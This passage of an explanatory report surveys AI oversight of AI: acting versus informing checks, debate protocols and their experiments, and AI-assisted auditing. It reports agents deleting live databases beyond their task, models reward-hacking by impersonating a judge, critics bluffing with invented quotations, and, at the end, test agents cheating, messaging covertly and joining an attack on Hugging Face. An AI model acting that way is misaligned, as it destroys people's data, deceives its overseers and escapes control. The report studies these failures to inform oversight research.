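# AI checks on AI: informing a human judge or acting without one

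## Who decides when one AI checks another

People who deploy AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to check them. The checking system may read the first system's answers, search the records of what it did, or inspect an action before it takes effect. In an informing check, the checking system finds evidence or makes arguments, and a person decides. In an acting check, the checking system approves, blocks or limits what the other system does, and a person may learn of it only later or not at all.

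Much of the need for checking comes from AI agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term for a system that adapts to its task, uses tools and interacts with its environment in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. A program that logs in to an old database and clears it out is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to do so is not. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). The distinction matters for checking because an agent with modest autonomy but very wide permissions can still do a great deal of damage.

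A check is adversarial when the checker's task is to find fault, usually because its developers reward it for the faults it finds. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a blog essay on how people might keep advanced AI safe, describes an audited system that earns reward for any answer people rate highly, and an auditor that earns reward for a compelling argument that a highly rated answer is misleading. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge (the person or model that gives the verdict), and the rules make one side's win the other's loss. Systems with separate rewards may still collude, that is, cooperate against the interest of the people relying on the check, and the essay counts this among the ways the whole scheme could fail.

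The most obvious reasons to use AI for checking are the volume and speed of decisions. Bengio and colleagues write that having a person approve each decision is "often impractical", for example in chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too fast. IMDA likewise says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow stops being workable at scale.

The other reason is that people cannot always tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what a human supervisor can do with them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. Researchers call the problem of supervising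 such work scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues proposed having another system point out the flaw, so that the person need only judge the flaw. That may be easier, but the criticism can also be flawed and then need a further critic.

The essay on Cold Takes illustrates the difficulty with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot assess the candidates directly. If the candidates criticise one another, the child may only have to check some basic facts, or the argument may quickly become too hard for the child to judge. The essay leaves open which would happen. On the evidence available in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that methods for helping people evaluate complex work with AI assistance had "limited reliability".

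### Evidence, decision and reversal

Laws and company policies often require that a human be "involved" in an automated process. This requirement conflates three questions: who finds the evidence, who decides, and who can reverse the decision afterwards. Only the second question is about the deciding point, the step at which a person or system settles whether to accept an output or let an action go ahead.

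Whether a person makes a decision is separate from whether a person can undo it. For example, a bank's fraud software can detect an odd payment and decide to freeze the card without human involvement, but a clerk can unfreeze it when the customer calls. In surgery, a surgeon may decide to operate after software reads the scan, and nobody can reverse the operation.

It is also hard to tell from an organisation chart who decides. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a process is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. One of the paper's cases is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers kept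 the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, advisers in public employment offices were allowed to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Drawing on earlier work, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective human oversight: a means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. A check that informs a human judge supplies the information but does not by itself provide the other three. For example, a longer report does not help an adviser whose manager forbids overriding the system.

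### A coding agent and a database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in July 2025, in which an agent from Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems.

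Little stood in the way of the deletion, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it was working on something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token (a stored digital key) on the user's machine, and the token carried the widest permissions Railway offers. Railway's programming interface, through which software sends it commands, verified the token, ran the deletion at once and offered no way to undo it. Had a person clicked "delete" on Railway's website, the data would have stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The backups also seemed to have vanished, but Railway restored the data, and Tom's Hardware reproduces an April 27 message in which PocketOS's founder announced the recovery. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through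 the programming interface.

Now suppose the agent must propose the deletion first, and something checks the proposal. In an invented example, a company's agents propose 1,010 deletions in a month. Of these, 1,000 are harmless, mostly old test copies, and 10 would destroy data the company needs. An AI checker flags 9 of the 10 harmful deletions, a catch rate of 90 percent, and 20 of the 1,000 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. So 20 of the 29 deletions it flags are harmless. When harmful actions are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if both rates look good.

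The company could arrange the check in four ways. The times below are invented too.

| Arrangement | Who finds the evidence | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Time per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides unaided | Person | Person | Person, if an undo exists | 5 minutes, plus the wait for the person |
| An AI system reports to a person | AI | Person | Person, if an undo exists | 1 minute, plus the wait for the person |
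| An AI system approves or blocks, and a person can overrule it later | AI | AI | Person, but an approval only if an undo exists | 2 seconds |
| AI systems restrain one another | AI | AI | AI systems, or nobody | A few seconds |

An unaided engineer would spend about 84 hours a month reviewing the 1,010 proposals, half of one person's working time, and the agents would be idle every night. The engineer would also make mistakes, and more of them late in the day. But the engineer may know things that appear in no record, for instance that a customer still depends on a database labelled "old".

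If an AI system inspects each proposal first and writes a short report, the engineer's time falls to about 17 hours. The checker's errors do harm only if the engineer accepts them. A false alarm takes the engineer a few minutes to check. A missed danger is worse because a clean report gives the engineer no reason to look further, though an engineer who knows the database may still stop the deletion. An engineer who approves whatever the report recommends will spend 17 hours to get the same results as the checker would alone, including one lost database.

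To save time, the company could send the engineer only the 29 flagged proposals, which would take less than two and a half hours at five minutes each. The checker would then approve 981 deletions that no person had looked at, including the harmful one it missed. For those 981, it would be an acting check, whatever the company calls it. Many real systems have this mixed form, so it is worth asking which cases reach a person.

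In the openly acting version, an automatic reviewer, a separate model of the kind that some coding products now include, blocks the 29 and lets the rest run, so the agents hardly wait. An engineer who finds a wrongly blocked deletion the next morning can allow it, and the company has lost a night. A wrongly approved deletion has already happened, and the engineer can reverse it only if the system has an undo. In Railway's case, deletions made through one channel could not be undone, while those made through another could be undone for 48 hours. The right to overrule an acting check therefore protects people far better against its false alarms than against its misses. A company that wants to let an AI system decide quickly should first make the decisions reversible, and IMDA lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk.

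The last arrangement leaves people out. One AI system proposes the deletion, and two others must both agree before it runs. If each of the two misses one harmful deletion in ten, and they miss them independently, together they will miss only one in a hundred. But their false alarms add up to about 40 in 1,000, and there is no engineer to release the blocked work. The assumption of independence is also weak, because two copies of the same model are likely to misread the same database in the same way. The second copy then adds almost nothing. If the systems collude, the catch rate could fall to zero. Nobody outside would notice either failure until a customer complained.

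How useful the engineer's judgment is depends partly on the capability gap, which is how much better the AI system being checked is at the relevant task than whoever judges it. Suppose the company tests the agent, the engineer and a reviewing model on 100 past deletions whose outcomes it knows. The agent correctly predicts whether the deletion lost needed data in 95 cases, the engineer in 80 and the reviewing model in 93. The gap is 15 points with the engineer as judge and 2 with the reviewing model, which is one argument for letting that model decide. But the gap varies with the task as well as the judge. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows the difference between a "production" system, which serves customers, and a "staging" system, which exists for testing, while an agent often does not or has it wrong. The engineer may well be better at telling them apart than an agent that writes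 far better code.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person reviews and approves each action before it runs, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. These terms are common in weapons policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon considers operators on the loop if they can monitor and halt a weapon's engagement of a target, and out of the loop if the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

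Office software needs finer distinctions, and IMDA's framework gives four levels of human involvement with an agent. At the closest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent asks only at failures or critical steps, such as deleting a database. At the fourth and loosest, a person observes and may audit the record afterwards.

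Having a human in the loop or on the loop doesn't settle who decides. An engineer who approves 1,010 deletions without reading them is in the loop, but the checker is deciding. A human on the loop may have too little time to intervene. Someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to notice the command, understand which database it referred to and stop it. The human may also lack the competence to check the machine. The EDPS quotes a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out the irony that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working well. Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot check the machine's decisions one by one and can only judge more generally whether they seem acceptable.

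Bainbridge was writing about industrial control, but the same problem arises when AI systems check one another, and it gets worse as the systems improve. A person might decide whether to allow a single action, whether to reverse it some hours later, or whether to set a general rule, such as that no agent may delete a production database. Human judgment may remain adequate for some of these decisions longer than for others. An engineer, for example, may lose the ability to judge individual deletions years before losing the ability to say which databases matter. How long human judgment remains adequate for each decision depends mainly on how fast the capability gap grows and how much good evidence narrows it for the judge, both of which researchers can measure. Whether people have a right to challenge such decisions even where the machine judges better is a moral and political question that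 catch rates cannot settle.

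## Debates between AI systems, decided by a person or a weaker model

In the original debate design by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question, such as whether a program contains a bug. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The judge may be told, for example, to prefer the debater who said the most useful true thing. Since one debater's reward is the other's loss, a debater can win by pointing out an error in the other's statements. Over many debates, training therefore pushes each system to look for errors and to avoid making them.

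Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each reply has to address the point in dispute, and a debater that drops it for a new one loses, so the debate stays on the passport. This keeps debates short enough for a person to follow, but it also makes the judge depend on the debaters to find the point that matters.

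The design rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and training should lead them to it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and it could hold for some subjects and fail for others. In their first test, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the programs revealed in turn. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was correct on 88.9 percent of the pictures, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy fell to 74.4 percent when the program arguing for a wrong digit did not have to name that digit in advance, because it could switch to a different one as pixels were revealed.

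Under the original rules, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. In most later experiments, researchers assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. They compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, often a wrong one, and the judge may ask it questions. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the second debater probably helped them.

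### How a small check can settle a large question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. On its own, H can settle only the problems in a class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution, x, and H checks it, they can settle problems in NP, such as large sudokus, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

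An opponent extends the range further. Alice offers x, Bob offers an objection y, and Alice wins if H accepts. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some x for which H accepts no matter which y Bob tries. Every further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds may grow as a power of the question's length, debate covers the whole of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect debaters reach the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because an older theorem already puts every such problem in this alternating form.

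For example, checking whether one number is prime is quick, but checking every number up to some large limit is slow. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 7. At least one figure must then be false, so Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

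| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge now checks a single number, sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and rules for Bob. The judge's only other work has been adding up Alice's figures. For the first 2³⁰ numbers, a little over a billion, the debate takes 30 splits instead of 4, but the judge still tests only one number. If Alice gives true counts throughout, Bob has no false figure to challenge.

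The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, however much computing power that takes, and that the judge makes no mistake in the last step. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the false figure, but a real debater may know that the opponent is wrong without knowing where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in polynomial time. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between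 1 and x into four ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of the four claims is false but can only guess which. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about it is true, and she wins.

In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater turns an easy question into several hard ones, and neither side can find the false part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For software, that would mean documenting why every part of the code works, and much of the benefit of debate would be lost.

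In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice then picks one subclaim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. In each round before the last, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by Bob's estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares Bob's probability with the human verdict. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she was right about whether the probability was too high or too low.

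If exactly one of Alice's claims about the four ranges is false, Bob says that each is 75 percent likely to be true. Alice doesn't know which one is false, so whichever she picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by a quarter. After the next split, Bob is off by about a sixteenth. Alice's reward soon shrinks to almost nothing, because to earn more she would have to point to a specific mistake in Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer who can't find the bug can still say which functions look doubtful, and the programmer then has to supply tests that show they work.

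The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is that Alice can split the problem into parts and knows the right answer to each. Another is that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To reverse the majority, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. A 100-line proof in which every line is essential has ρ = 100, since one wrong line invalidates it.

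If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is honest, so the procedure will reject some true answers. A dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections as errors on the side of safety, and suggest that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs.

The amount of computation and training required is another constraint. Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about a thousand debates.

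If the assumptions hold and training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob adapts to whatever strategy Alice has settled on, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is small and depends on how nearly the assumptions hold. This is an average over questions, so the judge may still get any particular debate wrong. The July 2026 version also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability did not support the proof. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a follow-up from October 2026, counts the protocol as progress on obfuscated arguments, after a period of doubt about the promise of splitting complex problems recursively.

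### People and models as judges

All of this theory assumes that the judge's final check is correct. But real judges start with their own beliefs, and Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, nothing Bob said would help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Early experiments mostly avoided the issue. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had no strong opinion at the start, and the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not see, so the judges had a lot to learn from any debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks without hidden texts, such as mathematics and coding. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge model answer the question itself.

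In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to test human and AI judges who already leaned one way. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people online, each of whom took part in only one session. In the debate sessions, judges chose a statement and rated their confidence, read the debate, and then chose and rated again.

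Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among judges who read a debate and then answered the question it addressed. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 38 of them right before the debate and 53 after. Among judges who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A third group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, so the debate may have helped them with the related question, but the increase is not statistically significant.

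These results are encouraging for debate but weaker than the headline gain of 16 points suggests. The debate group started, by chance, ten points below the consultancy group, so comparing gains overstates debate's advantage. After the sessions the two groups were nine points apart, and with fewer than a hundred people in each, that difference could be chance. The study does establish that the debate group improved, but only to 57.6 percent accuracy on questions with two options, where guessing would average 50 percent.

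Carro and colleagues also ran more than 75,000 judgments by language models. Some model judges simply received the question. The researchers told others to hold a general belief about the topic, which was right for half of them and wrong for the rest. The human judges had been balanced in the same way, so about half began with a wrong belief. The table gives rounded percentages of correct answers.

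| Judge | Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51 | 49 |
| People | Debate | 41 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no planted belief | Debate | 85 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, no planted belief | Debate | 86 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2, no planted belief | Debate | 85 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no planted belief | Debate | 92 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no planted belief | Debate | 93 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, planted belief | Debate | 52 | 51 |
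| GPT-4o, planted belief | Debate | 54 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, planted belief | Debate | 50 | 60 |

Without planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 among the five commercial models improved by a statistically significant amount. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, did worst, falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. With planted beliefs, the effect of debate varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward its initial belief, going from 91 to 93 percent when that belief was right and from 13 to 8 percent when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent when it started with a wrong belief. Carro and colleagues caution that they told the models both to keep their assigned view and to revise it for a strong enough reason, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

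Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points of accuracy by reading the debates but was still right far more often than the people who had gained sixteen. Without a planted belief, Gemini 3 Flash answered 93 percent of the 100 questions correctly before it read any debate. The facts were probably in the models' training data, which left debate little to add, whereas the people had been chosen partly for being wrong. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to whether people or models are better judges. It is more informative about whether argument can change the mind of a person who starts out mistaken, and it seems that it can.

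The model and human judges also differed in how much less capable they were than the debaters. The commercial models were nearly as capable as Claude Opus 4.5, and Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best at some intermediate capability gap. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, while a much weaker one cannot evaluate what they say. The human results do not fit this explanation well, since people presumably had the largest gap and still benefited.

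An earlier experiment used COVID-19, a subject on which people hold firmer views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several factual claims after questioning either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides (debate) or a single copy (consultancy). Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Accuracy after debate was 15 points higher than after consultancy among people with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics it was about 5 points higher, though that difference may be due to chance.

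Much of debate's advantage in that study comes from a lone consultant's ability to mislead judges. The consultant argued for the false answer about half the time, and when it did, only 49 percent of judges who had started with the right answer kept it. When it argued for the truth, 75 percent of judges who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. GPT-4o was evidently persuasive whether its answer was true or false, and having an opponent limited the harm. Among people with mainstream beliefs, 23 percent of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with only 9 percent of debates. An organisation that already hears from several independent advisers should therefore expect less benefit from debate than these comparisons suggest.

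Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges than Carro and colleagues did. GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time after debates, about the same as people. It was right 78.5 percent of the time when the researchers gave it a human participant's demographic profile and beliefs and let the debaters see them. Both studies gave models beliefs through instructions, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps. The effect depends on the model, the subject and the wording, but it is hard to be more specific.

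### Juries of judges

A single judge may be biased, so several might do better, and Irving and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote. To estimate its effect, Carro and colleagues sorted their human judges into groups and counted the votes. The groups' majority answers rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent correct after debate. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the figure rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest accuracy that people reached in the study. The researchers computed both figures from people's individual answers, so nobody has yet tested such a jury in practice.

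Among judges who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate, 75 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all judges. An organisation could therefore accept only the confident verdicts, but in this sample it would then have no verdict in nearly three quarters of cases.

Discussion barely changed people's accuracy. Those who talked a debate over in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time beforehand and 62.2 percent afterward. Those who deliberated with two language models went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

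Panels of models did worse. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three, and requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The copies tended to side with the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right planted belief gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong one corrected it in only 17.7 percent. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse tendency, and discussion among seven mixed judges raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. It is unclear whether the mix of models made the difference, because the mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles. Still, the result fits the idea that juries work by cancelling out errors, which copies of one model tend to share.

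### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a condition, which can be checked in advance, to explain why some model judges benefit from debate and others don't. In their version of debate, a strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic of the same strength says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. This consultancy is harder to beat than one in which the advocate argues for the wrong answer half the time, because the proposer always argues for an answer it actually gave.

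In three of the five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, the score hardly changed.

The successful pairings differed from the failures in two ways. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In sessions without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, the judge in one of the two failures, did its own verification in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that share fell to between 16 and 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. This resembles automation bias in people.

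A second round of argument made no measurable difference. Where the critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. For labelling answers, one independent criticism may therefore work almost as well as a longer debate, with fewer resources. This is in slight tension with the theory of debate, in which the power comes from many rounds.

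A reader who commented on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, objected that the format was a grader with some scaffolding, not a debate. The researchers conceded that it was not adversarial. The same reader pointed out that macro-F1 can mislead. On a balanced set of problems, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5 if it says "correct" half the time, but about 0.4 if it says "correct" 90 percent of the time. Debate might therefore raise the score just by making the judge say "wrong" more often. That would also produce more false alarms, but in the three successful pairings the catch rate for wrong solutions rose by 7 to 10 points while false alarms stayed roughly level, so the improvement there seems real. Because the study covered only five pairings, the proposed condition is a plausible hypothesis at best.

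All of these experiments used free-form debate, in which the debaters write ordinary prose within a length limit and don't have to split a claim into parts. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of that format. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to do better with stricter rules, but its guarantees are so far mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build its rules into the training of language models.

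### Debate as an automatic training signal

Irving and colleagues meant debate chiefly as a way to train AI systems. Each verdict becomes a reward, which makes the winning behaviour more likely. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate or a judge. Since training takes far more debates than people have time to read, they proposed that people judge some of them and that a second model learn to predict the human verdicts and judge the rest. Developers could check this model by having people judge the same debates.

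The judge can also be a model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win reading-comprehension debates before a model judge, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that any training of this kind rewards persuading the judge, which is not always the same as being right. They propose a collaborative procedure instead.

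The largest test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged throughout training. One model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising one as Bob. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and the training algorithm adjusted the model accordingly. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

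For comparison, they trained the same model without Bob, using a standard method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model soon began to reward-hack, meaning it found ways to please the judge without solving the problem. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

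With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts largely kept their reliability for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues argue convincingly that this stability matters more than the higher peak. Where nobody knows the correct answers, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines after its peak will probably leave them with a worse model than they think they have.

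The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising criticisms that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also cite concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

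Instructions to behave well did not help much, because the reward overrode them. One version of Bob's prompt asked for an honest broker who would confirm correct solutions. But by the end of training, Bob rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem, exactly as under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice. Similarly, when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training still recovered nearly the same peak accuracy, because solving the problem remained the easiest way to win.

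The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed these claims. Allowing Alice a rebuttal restored accuracy to nearly that of an ordinary debate before the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals useless, but they were labelling finished answers, with judges that either checked the critic's claims or gained nothing from the critic. A rebuttal may matter more when training has taught the critic to exploit a judge that is easy to fool.

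In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob directly, and Bob quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too noisy or too hard to change. A critic that is more accurate than the judge may still fail to convince it, and making the critic more capable may not solve that.

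In this form of debate, the judge model decides which behaviour training strengthens, and no person reads the arguments before they affect training. People still chose the judge, wrote the prompts and set the word limit. They could tell that the judge was being fooled because the mathematics problems had known answers. Kenton and colleagues want to extend the method to tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, where developers would have to detect the same exploitation some other way.

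## AI-assisted auditing with a human verdict

In AI-assisted auditing, AI systems search records of what an AI system has been doing and report to human investigators, who decide what happened and what to do about it. The records may be transcripts of the audited system's work or test conversations that the investigators staged. A debate begins with a question and two answers, but investigators seldom have a question that precise.

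### From records to a verdict

Someone first chooses which records to collect. An AI system reads them in pieces and flags passages that fit a description, such as "the agent tries to hide something from a person". Other AI systems group the flagged passages, rate them and write summaries. Each step leaves out some of the material, so the investigators reach a verdict having read only the summaries and some of the original passages.

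| Step | What the investigators no longer see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Activity that nobody logged or handed over | The records are complete and unaltered |
| Searching and flagging | Every passage the search passed over | The search recognises the behaviour in all its forms |
| Grouping and rating | Low-rated passages, and differences within a group | Important cases got high ratings |
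| Summarising | The context of each case | The summary is fair and leaves out nothing that matters |
| Following up | Cases they have no time to open | The opened cases are typical |

Losses compound across the three stages. Suppose the records contain 90 percent of the harmful acts, the search flags 80 percent of those, and the summaries mention 90 percent of what the search flagged. The investigators then learn of about 65 percent of the harmful acts. As with a clean report on a database deletion, nothing prompts them to look for the other 35 percent.

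### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of data called the flag. Tens of thousands of agents took part, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

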